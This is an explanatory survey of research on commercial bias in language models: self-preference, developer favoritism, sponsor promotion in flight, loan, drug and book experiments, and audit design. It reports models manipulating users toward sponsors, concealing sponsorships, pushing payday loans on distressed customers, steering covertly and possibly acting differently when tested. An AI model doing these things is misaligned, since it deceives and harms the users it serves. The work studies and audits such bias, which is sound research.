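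One line of instructions can change whether a model favors its own name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match each word in a list of good and bad words with one of two names, such as GPT and Gemini. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favored its own name in 90% to 98% of its matches. Through the API, the figure was 51% to 53%, close to chance. Telling the API version that it was ChatGPT restored the preference. When told it was a competitor, the model favored that competitor's name over GPT more than 99% of the time.

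The preference extended to companies and, more weakly, to products. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it rated security software built on GPT at 5.74 out of 7 and equivalent software built on Gemini at 5.62. When they told it that it was Gemini, the ratings were 5.60 and 5.88. These differences are small, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the method is still useful because an auditor can change only the name a model is given for itself, just as a brand swap changes only the name on a product.

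### How models rank their makers

When a user asks which AI model to use, the assistant has to judge its own developer's competitors. Parikh compared Anthropic's models with other developers' models and found that Anthropic's recommended Claude much more often.

In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with the products' benchmark performance. On average, models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than their benchmark performance warranted, which is equivalent to moving the company up one place in every fifth ranking. OpenAI's models promoted their own products the most.

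That is a small effect, and a benchmark is an imperfect guide to what a user needs. A model may also lack information about products released after its training. Control models can also help here. If OpenAI's models rank an OpenAI product 0.2 positions above its benchmark position and competitors' models do the same, the whole gap could come from the product's reputation. If competitors' models rank it at its benchmark position, self-promotion is a better explanation.

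*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, had neither kind of baseline. It used prompts designed to bring out manipulative behavior, including brand bias, which it defined as making the chatbot's own company or products seem better in any way. The average rate of brand bias across 14 models was 29%, with GPT-4 at 64% and Mistral 7B at 1%.

Those rates can't separate bias from accurate praise, because GPT-4 was a leading model and other companies' models might have praised it too. The scoring was also open to bias, because three AI models judged the answers and the Gemini judge was more lenient toward Gemini models than the other two were. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products, but their data cover only what the models wrote, which doesn't establish that anyone designed them to write it.

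A model can also favor its developer by playing down bad news about it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They compared how each company's models discussed its controversies with how other companies' models discussed the same controversies, and with how its own models discussed other companies' controversies. The second comparison accounts for models that are lenient toward every company.

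Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI significantly favored their own companies. They found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible favoritism, the effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. For each of the four companies, the newest model showed the least favoritism. That could be a real improvement, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test. Finke and Casper say their results don't show whether the companies intended the favoritism, caused it by accident or trained models that developed it on their own.

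### What counts as affiliation

Google owns both Gemini and Google Cloud, but OpenAI's tie to Microsoft is harder to classify, and the two companies amended their partnership while Catal and colleagues were running their study. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the two companies' services separated. GPT-5.4 Mini's agentic bias of 18.2 points included 15.0 points toward OpenAI's services and 3.2 toward Azure, though the Azure portion was not significant. In direct generation, GPT-5.4 had a bias of 3.6 points toward OpenAI and 3.2 points against Azure, which nearly canceled out in the combined result.

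Anthropic's models would be even harder to test, because both Amazon and Google have invested in the company. They can't serve as neutral controls for either investor's services. If they favored Amazon over Google, an auditor would have to decide whether that was affiliation bias toward Amazon or evidence against bias toward Google.

Acquisitions offer a clearer test. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, and OpenAI bought Statsig, which companies use to test new features on some of their customers. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same open-ended questions about the same projects. Claude Code recommended Bun in 63% of its answers about JavaScript tools, compared with 13% for Codex. Codex recommended Statsig in 27% of its answers about feature testing. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its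 answers but never as its main recommendation.

An auditor comparing only these two products can't tell whether each favors its own company's tool or avoids its competitor's. The Bun figures also come from only 30 answers per agent. Ong cautions that documentation and training data could produce the same pattern. Anthropic may also have bought Bun partly because Bun already suited its products. Testing model versions from before and after each acquisition would help, since a preference that predates the purchase can't be a result of it.

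Supply relationships are less clear. Ong found that Codex recommended Cloudflare's service for running code close to users in 49% of its answers, compared with 9% for Claude Code. Amplifying (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots agent builds apps by default on OpenAI's own platform, which Cloudflare powers. The platform is plainly the developer's own product, but whether an independent recommendation of Cloudflare counts as affiliation bias depends on how broadly the auditor defines a partner. It is best to settle that definition before collecting data and to report results separately for owned companies, investors and partners.

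### Whether the controls are neutral

Catal and colleagues describe their controls as unaffiliated rather than neutral. DeepSeek and xAI made two of the three control models, and these two developers' models showed the most favoritism in Finke and Casper's study. Favoritism toward xAI may not affect a choice between Amazon and Google, but it shows that a model unaffiliated with a given company can still have strong preferences.

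Control models can also share the bias that the auditor wants to measure. A control trained on Gemini's answers may have learned to prefer Google's services too, in which case subtracting its rate from Gemini's would hide part of Gemini's bias. A control that avoids Google for some unrelated reason would make the bias look larger.

Using more control models from a wider range of developers reduces the effect of any one model. For a question about Google's services, an auditor can also use models from Amazon, IBM and other companies with no tie to Google, as long as the models' preference for their own developers' services doesn't distort the comparison. In VIBench's direct tests, adding all eight of these models to the three controls raises the average rate for Google only from 28.2% to 28.4%.

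### Whether knowing your own documentation is favoritism

A developer has good reasons to train its model on the manuals and code examples for its own products. Customers expect Gemini to know how Google Cloud works, and a model that knows one service well may write more reliable code for it. Recommending that service could then be good advice, even if a rival service is just as good.

That defense requires evidence that the model's code works better with its developer's services. An auditor could have the model write the same program for each provider, run the programs and compare how often they work. If Gemini's code for Google succeeded 95% of the time and its code for Amazon 70%, a preference for Google would help a user who wanted working code immediately. If both succeeded 95% of the time, better knowledge would be a weak justification for the preference. VIBench records which service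 the code uses, not whether the code works, so it can't test this defense.

VIBench's prompts with listed services partly test whether a model favors its developer's service only because it knows too little about the others. These prompts include the names of the software packages and the main commands, which should reduce the bias if lack of knowledge is the cause. The bias fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash in direct generation but not in agentic work, and it grew for Nova Pro in direct generation.

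Even if the preference is well founded, the developer could have the model's answers include the alternatives and a note that the model is most accurate about the developer's own service. The user could then decide whether easier coding was worth depending on that developer.

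## Experiments in which a model is told to promote a sponsor

A model with no tie to any airline can still favor one if the operator, the company that runs the assistant, asks it to. Researchers simulate this by writing a sponsorship deal into the system prompt, or putting an advertisement before the user's question, and recording how the model answers. Because they create the incentive themselves, they know what the model was responding to, which an auditor of a deployed assistant rarely does. But their results are not evidence that any real operator has given its assistant such an incentive.

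### Sponsored flights at nearly twice the price

In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, 18 of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

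The average rate was 83% for Grok-4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen-3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Two rewordings of the sponsorship text made no significant difference.

Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's job and circumstances to suggest wealth or hardship. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for Gemini 3 Pro. Its results section reports 0% for poorer customers and a gap of 57 percentage points, while its introduction reports 27% for poorer customers and 74% for wealthier ones. By either set of figures, an auditor who posed only as a poorer customer would have underestimated how often Gemini favors a sponsor.

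Reasoning before answering didn't reliably protect customers. It raised the rate for wealthier customers by an average of 17.5 percentage points. It lowered the rate for poorer customers by 9 points, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so the average effect could be zero. Larger Claude and Gemini models favored the customer more than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favored the customer less.

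### Whether the size of the commission matters

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for the customer's wealth and the operator's commission. They then described each model's choices with the formula

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. α is the baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β the response to the customer's extra cost and γ the response to the operator's commission.

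Dividing by wealth makes the same price gap count for less when the customer is rich. If the sponsored flight costs $750 more, the middle fraction is −0.75 for someone with $1,000 and −0.0075 for someone with $100,000.

Most models adjusted their recommendations to the customer's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

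On average, models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 21.4% of the time to customers who could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time to customers who could afford neither.

### Seven ways to favor a sponsor

Wu and colleagues listed seven ways a model can put a sponsor ahead of the customer, such as recommending the wrong flight. The list draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation and on US consumer-protection policy. They tested the first five with flights and the last two with other services.

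| Situation | How the model could favor the sponsor | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, with the sponsored one more expensive | Recommend the expensive one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The customer asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Bring up the sponsor's product | 31% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and settings |
| The model describes both products | Describe the sponsor's more favorably, or lie | More favorable in 0% to 97% of answers that brought it up; no false facts found |
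| The customer might distrust a sponsored suggestion | Leave out the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The sponsored product has a drawback, here its price | Leave out the drawback | 21% on average |
| The model can do the task itself | Promote a sponsor that does the same task | From 0% for three models to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| The sponsor's product is likely to harm the customer | Recommend it anyway | At least 60% for nine of ten models; 0% to 1% for Claude 4.5 Opus |

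A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably, but it left out the sponsorship in at least 95% of the answers that mentioned that flight. GPT-5.1 never promoted a study service to a student with a math problem, but it usually interrupted a booking to suggest a sponsored airline. The researchers measured only what the customer could read, so leaving out the sponsorship doesn't prove that a model meant to hide it.

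Some of the figures are uncertain. The paper's text reports that Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight for 28% of poorer customers and 50% of wealthier ones, but its table shows 56% to 90%.

### A replication with twelve models

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models. They ran 100 trials per model for each experiment, with a mix of wealthy and poor customers, reasoning settings and wordings of the sponsorship text.

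Their first attempt failed in three ways, all because of choices in their code that the original paper had left open. The judge model, which scored the answers, was limited to 64 tokens (word fragments) and could use them all on hidden reasoning before giving a verdict. The program then recorded the answer as unclear, so the sponsored flight's rate came out at 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. Some models also returned their replies in a different data field, which the program stored as blank. Finally, the judge could read the tested model's private reasoning. If that reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed, although the customer would never have seen it.

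None of these faults caused an obvious crash, and an auditor could easily have published the results. Maier and colleagues found the faults only because their numbers differed from those in the earlier study. A first audit of a new assistant has no earlier results to compare against. Publishing the code and the raw answers would let others look for such mistakes.

After the corrections, Phi-4-mini recommended the sponsored flight least often, at 17%, and Qwen3.5-9B most often, at 81%. The average was 47% for the ten open-weight models and 53% for the two OpenAI models. This confirms that many models respond to a sponsorship suggestion, but the effect was weaker than in the original study, since only three of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to wealthier customers, as models did on average in the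 original study.

These rates depended heavily on which model judged the answers. In the same set of answers from the open-weight models, GPT-4o found a sponsored recommendation in 47%, gpt-oss-120b in 65% and GPT-4o mini in 71%. The judges differed even more on whether an answer had concealed the sponsorship, with rates of 33% for GPT-4o and 5% for gpt-oss-120b. An audit that relies on one judge should therefore compare that judge's labels with human labels, particularly on questions open to interpretation, such as whether a disclosure was clear.

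Maier and colleagues also repeated the test of wealth and commission on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model recommended the sponsored option 10% to 15% of the time to a customer with $500 and 88% to 93% of the time to a customer with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by only a few points. If a deployed assistant behaved this way, an airline paying a 1% commission would gain almost as many recommendations as one paying 20%.

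They present their baseline of α = 0.81 as a close match for the original 0.86, but the two numbers are probably on different scales. Their α is an input to σ, which converts 0.81 to a probability of 69%. The original values all lie between 0 and 1 and seem to be probabilities already. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning has an α of 0 and never recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier customers, whereas putting 0 into σ would give 50%. If the original values are probabilities, the figures to compare are 69% and 86%.

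Another result clearly failed to replicate. In the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned the sponsored airline in 73% to 86% of answers to customers who had asked for a different one, but Maier and colleagues found that it did so in 11%. The model may have changed, or the code may still have differed in some way. Either way, the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

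### A short request that nearly removed the effect

Maier and colleagues then tested whether customers could protect themselves. They added one of four requests, each no longer than 30 tokens, to the customer's message.

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
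| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any system instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Drop the booking site's role and act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations more than an instruction from the operator did. GPT-4o's rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 45% to 26% when the system prompt told it to serve only the customer, and to zero with the table request. IBM's small granite-4.0-micro was the model most resistant to the table request, still recommending the sponsored flight 8% of the time.

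The paper's title overstates the table's effect, because Maier and colleagues didn't test a table alone. The most successful request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and the second request gave nearly the same rule without a table and worked almost as well. Their results show that models usually obey a customer who states exactly how to choose. Stating such a rule is easy for two similar flights but much harder for insurance or running shoes. A customer also can't compare products that the assistant leaves out of the table.

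Maier and colleagues argue that teaching people to write such requests is the strongest remedy they measured, and they also expect price-comparison services to limit the harm. They make an exception for harmful products such as payday loans, which are short-term loans with very high costs. They argue that someone who needs money immediately is in no position to compare offers, so the model itself has to refuse. In their version of the loan test, the ten open-weight models promoted a payday lender to a customer in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

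That argument is plausible, but the researchers tried their four requests only on flights, so nobody knows whether asking for a table of interest rates would help a borrower. Their scoring program also counted any mention of a payday loan as promotion, even a warning against one. They checked 30 answers by hand and put the error rate below 2%, but even finding no errors in 30 answers can't rule out a rate of about 10%. At that rate, most of the answers would still have promoted a loan.

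### A drug advertisement with no instruction attached

A model can favor a sponsor even if the operator doesn't ask it to. In November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published an experiment in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which the only commercial influence was an advertisement. According to Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered 33 physician-written clinical cases, either alone or after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

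The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The audit used paired prompts, so the difference of nearly 13 percentage points estimates the advertisement's effect. The full analysis covered 258,559 answers.

*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (Jeannot, 2026) reports an experiment in which an advertisement described a drug but did not ask the model to recommend it. The advertisement's effect on recommendations exceeded 20 points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, but the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the model never chose the drug without the advertisement and always chose it when the advertisement was present. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure.

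These results seem to conflict with those from Allouah and colleagues' simulated shop, where a "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to buy a product. This may be because the drug advertisement gave the model claims to repeat, while the label added no information about the product. Jeannot reports that when the model chose the advertised drug, its answers repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% when it did not.

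The models mentioned the advertisement in 29.9% of a sample of free-text answers. The rate was 5% for GPT-4.1 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence stayed the same, so readers could not tell from it that the models' choices had changed.

The advertisements mostly shifted the choice among medically acceptable treatments, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. Shryock quotes Omar's warning that "influence could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations", because such evaluations check whether the answer is sound. An auditor can detect this influence only by asking the same question with and without the advertisement.

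The experiment put a single advertisement in the prompt and allowed one question per conversation. Its results therefore apply to assistants whose model reads the advertisement, but may not apply to those that display one separately beside the answer. Evidence from deployed health assistants is scarce. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering.

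### Whether the models are just following instructions

Operators have good reasons to tell a model what to promote. A shoe retailer may want its assistant to suggest the retailer's own brand, and few people would call a human salesperson biased for doing the same. Developers also need models that follow system prompts, because operators can't build reliable products without them. On this view, a high rate in the flight experiment shows only that the model follows instructions.

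The sponsors were random, so the rate shouldn't be treated as a sign of the model's own commercial loyalties. Much of the responsibility also lies with whoever writes the system prompt. But obedience doesn't explain all the results. The flight instruction was a suggestion, and Claude 4.5 Opus followed it 28% of the time while Grok-4.1 Fast followed it 83% of the time. Developers can evidently produce a model that gives more weight to the customer's interests.

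In the loan test, the system prompt told the models to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. A model that strictly followed this instruction would have assessed whether an expensive loan benefits someone in serious financial trouble. The math test had a similar condition. Every model solved the student's problem, so promoting a study service was unnecessary, but most models still promoted one in some answers.

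GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini also went against a direct instruction. When Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, the models usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. The drug experiment didn't include an instruction for models to follow.

In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied which party a shopping agent acts for. This complements the flight experiment, where the model always worked for the booking site. If an agent favors sponsors only when it represents the shop, its role is probably responsible, but if it also favors them when it represents the buyer, the bias can't be explained by obedience to the shop alone.

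### How well a chatbot can steer people

None of the experiments on models alone measured whether users act on the recommendations. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues did, using a catalog of 5,495 titles and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no better on average than the rest.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
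|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were sponsored. It is zero for participants who noticed no steering.

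Talking to a neutral chatbot did not produce a significantly higher rate than using the search page (26.8% versus 22.4%). The large increase came when the researchers told the model to persuade, and the size of the increase did not differ significantly between the five models.

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% is an imprecise estimate of the labels' effect. Given the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one, so differences between the two groups of participants may have affected the result. Even a 12-point reduction would leave sponsored books far above the 20% expected by chance.

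### Steering by neglecting the alternatives

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by making the others look worse. When told to persuade, they added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. They also gave unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often, and wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book. They rarely made outright false claims.

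Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the conversation contained more of these caveats and flat descriptions. Enthusiastic praise was not linked to their choices, perhaps because almost every sponsored book received it. These are only correlations, since the model decided what to write in response to each participant.

An audit that measures only mention rates can miss favoritism, because a chatbot could name the same five books in every conversation and still steer most readers to one of them. Auditors can also compare how many words the chatbot gives each product and how often it attaches a warning. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines the possibility that, in longer conversations, an agent could steer a buyer through the questions it chooses to ask.

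### Whether the steered readers were worse off

After choosing a book, participants could exchange it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions, so participants steered by a persuasive chatbot didn't value their choice measurably less than the others did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, compared with a nonsignificant 1.2 points for the search page.

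Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But the choice may have mattered little to most participants, since roughly two-thirds preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. People may be easier to steer between novels they would enjoy about equally than when they are spending their own money on a laptop or a mortgage. The study covered one type of product in a single session, so it can't settle this.

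### Why complaints cannot replace audits

The e-book study suggests that few users would report an assistant to a regulator or operator for steering them. Most people with a persuasive chatbot reported no steering even when the researchers asked them directly. Ordinary users aren't asked after each purchase, so even fewer of them would report it.

The study's figures imply that about 12% of people using the search page reported bias, although that page did not significantly raise sponsored choices. The rate was similar, at 14.6%, for the chatbot that hid its aim, which doubled sponsored choices compared with chance. Complaint counts could therefore be almost the same for an ordinary search page and a chatbot that covertly promotes a sponsor.

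People who noticed the persuasive chatbot's steering identified which books it was promoting with 80.1% accuracy. Among people who noticed steering on the search page, accuracy was 24.4%, not much better than guessing. Complaints from people who notice a chatbot's steering could help an auditor decide what to test first.

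## Where brand preferences form in training

An audit of a finished assistant can show that it prefers a brand, but not when it acquired that preference. A few developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. Researchers can ask every checkpoint the same question and see when the answer changes. If a model favors Chrome before a stage and Firefox after it, something in that stage caused the change. This narrows the possible causes, because each stage uses different data and a different training method, but it doesn't identify which training examples were responsible.

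### From naming a brand to picking one

Parikh surveyed finished models, then used checkpoints to trace the pattern found in the survey. The survey covered 102 models and 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. Parikh asked each model to name a brand, to choose one and to recommend one, eight times each. In a fourth version, run four times, Parikh asked for recommendations and then asked which one the model would pick.

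| | Name | Choose | Recommend | Recommend, then pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories (out of 42) where the models' most common brand differed from the one they named | 0 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| Answers that matched the brand the same model usually named | 89% | 73% | 57% | 31% |

Singapore Airlines replaced Delta, DuckDuckGo replaced Google, Signal replaced WhatsApp and Aldi replaced Walmart. Some of the new brands were not specialists, such as Hyundai, which replaced Tesla, and Apple, which replaced Dell. For each of the twelve developers with at least three models in the survey, the most common brand changed in 55% to 74% of categories. On a subset of 14 models, rewording the request for a recommendation left the leading brand unchanged in at least 34 of 39 categories.

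The models gave brands' fame little weight, rather than avoiding famous brands. When a model's list of suggestions included the brand it usually named, that brand came first on the list 60% of the time but was the final pick only 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random draw from those lists.

Models also often give the same answer to questions unrelated to brands. When Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick a word for *The One-Word Census*, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. Agreement between models from different developers is therefore poor evidence that a brand deserves its recommendation.

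### Comparing two brands by log-probability

Base models are hard to survey in this way, because they continue text instead of answering requests. Parikh therefore read the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to brand names. A model builds a name from tokens, and the log-probability of the whole name is the sum

ln P(brand) = ln P(first token) + ln P(second token, given the first) + …

Parikh gave every checkpoint the same list of three brands: the one the surveyed models usually named, the one they usually picked, and another that they recommended. The prompt asked which one the model would pick, and the reply already began with "I'd pick". The measure was

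share = P(picked brand) / [P(picked brand) + P(named brand)]

If a checkpoint gave Brooks a probability of 6% and Nike 2%, for example, the share for Brooks would be 75%. Parikh showed each list in both orders, because base models favor the brand that comes first, and averaged the shares over the 26 categories. Long names tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, but this matters little when comparing the same two names at different stages.

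### What changed at preference tuning

Three open models had checkpoints for every training stage: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. The table shows how many percentage points preference tuning moved each model toward the picked brand. The last column shows the results of repeating the test on lists of suggestions that the models had written themselves.

| Model | Change on the fixed lists | 90% interval | Change on the model's own lists |
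|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +24 | 16 to 33 | +14 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +16 | 7 to 25 | +14 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +11 | 6 to 16 | +9 |

On the fixed lists, the share stayed close to the base model's level after fine-tuning on example conversations, and changed little after reinforcement learning. A fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, has only a base and a final version, and its share rose from 58% to 79% between the two.

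Preference tuning seems to have strengthened existing associations. In 16 categories, models recommended a different brand from the one they named. Phrasing a sentence as advice raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 of those categories, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one.

Parikh searched the tuning data for requests for advice in the 26 categories and found almost nothing that could have taught these choices directly. In OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, the preferred answer named the picked brand first only three times, and the rejected answer did so once. The example conversations from the earlier stage named the market leader first more often (43 answers) than the picked brand (8). The search could not rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data.

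A similar shift occurred outside shopping. The surveyed models named ketchup when asked for a sauce but pesto when asked to choose one. In OLMo 3 7B, the probability of choosing pesto was 5% in the base model, 27% after fine-tuning and 67% after preference tuning, while the probability of choosing ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Preference tuning therefore seems to have taught the model a general sense of what a good choice sounds like, which affected the brands it chose.

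### Limits of the study

The results for each training stage come from three models that share a developer and much of their training recipe. The survey shows that the preference is widespread, but other companies may use different methods, so it may not form the same way everywhere. The questions were also short and gave no details about the buyer.

The timing is less clear for two of the models. When Parikh sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B instead of reading probabilities, the picked brand's share on the model's own lists rose only from 34% to 36% at preference tuning, then reached 42% after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3.1 32B's direct recommendations had already shifted considerably during fine-tuning, though its picks from a list had not.

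Parikh discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 helped run the tests, build the analysis and draft the text, and that several Claude models were also subjects of the study. The research questions and interpretation were Parikh's own. Claude's involvement matters most for the AI assistant category, where the models picked Claude. Parikh notes that Anthropic's own models inflated that result. The conclusions about training depend much less on it, and other researchers can repeat the training tests on the public checkpoints.

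### Whether judge models pass on their taste

All three models used a form of preference tuning called direct preference optimization (DPO), which gives each answer the score

β × ln(P_new / P_old)

where P_old is the answer's probability before tuning, P_new is its probability under the model in training, and β is a constant that controls the strength of the update. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. A model can therefore learn from any consistent difference between the two sets of answers, even if none of them mentions a shoe.

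Parikh suspects that brand preferences come from the models that judge which answers are better. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one. Parikh found categories where GPT-4o and the base model favored different brands, then had the model from each training stage choose between the two. Preference tuning shifted the choice toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh had to use the current GPT-4o, which may differ from the version that rated Tulu's data.

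This supports the theory less than it appears to. Preference tuning tended to favor brands that the base model was less likely to recommend, so it might have shifted the choice toward any sensible alternative to the base model's top brand. A stricter test would compare the brand GPT-4o recommends with one that only an unrelated model recommends.

In half of the OLMo models' preference pairs, judge models chose the better answer. The other half had no judge and treated an answer from Qwen 3 32B as better than one from a much smaller model. Preference tuning did not clearly move either OLMo model toward Qwen's favorite brands. The changes were −4 and +3 points, both compatible with zero.

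A study of another trait suggests that judges may be only part of the explanation. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% at preference tuning, although the data contained no clear examples of this behavior. Training only on the half of the data made without a judge produced a rate of 35%, while training on the judged data produced less than half of the full increase. When the researchers reversed the labels in the data made without a judge, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

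Blank and colleagues also trained 15 versions, varying which pair of models wrote the preferred and rejected answers. The ratio between the two writing models' own rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results. By the same logic, if Qwen 3 32B recommends Brooks more often than its small counterpart does, tuning on their answers could shift a model toward Brooks. Parikh's test used only the larger model's favorite brand, so it could have missed this effect. The most direct test would be to retrain a model with different judges or answer writers and compare its brand choices, which neither study did.

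*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that score answers during training, both trained by the same developer on the same preference data. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". The paper traces such differences to the underlying pretrained models. A preference that a judge introduces at preference tuning could therefore come from the web text on which another company trained the judge's base model.

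Judges also tend to favor models trained on the judges' own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama, then had the same three models judge the small models' answers. Each comparison used two judges and a student of each. In four of the six comparisons, the judges gave their own students win rates that averaged 16% to 28% above the mean of both judges' win rates for the same student. The other two comparisons showed almost no difference. The experiment didn't involve brands, but it shows that a judge's preferences are not a neutral measure of quality.

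### How this fits with popularity bias

Parikh's results seem to conflict with those of Monaco and colleagues, who found that assistants mentioned brands more often the more people searched for them. But Monaco and colleagues counted every mention, while Parikh looked at the final pick. In Parikh's survey, the brand a model usually named still appeared in most of its lists of suggestions. An auditor who measured mention rates would therefore find a high rate for the market leader in the same conversations where the model usually picked another brand.

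A model can learn about a brand in training and still leave it out of its recommendations. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* found that models never suggested Craftsman when asked for a cordless drill or L.L.Bean when asked for a hiking jacket. When the prompt described a buyer's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When it used language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The models had evidently learned about both brands but did not associate them with an ordinary request.

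As the brand swaps also suggested, fame could help a brand appear in an answer without helping it beat other well-known brands. Auditors could therefore conclude that a model favors market leaders if they report only mentions, or that it neglects those brands if they report only final picks.

### How often a brand appears in web text

The simplest theory of popularity bias is that models favor the names that appear most often in their training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested part of this theory in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, which was possible because OLMo's training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 names, including 400 products, appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of that text. They then asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular and turned each model's answers into a ranking. For products, the rankings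 correlated with the counts at 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one.

Those correlations are high partly because the researchers selected the most and least frequent names. Among the 200 most frequent products, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.43. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training counts more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. However, they report correlations only with training counts, so the results don't establish that comparison.

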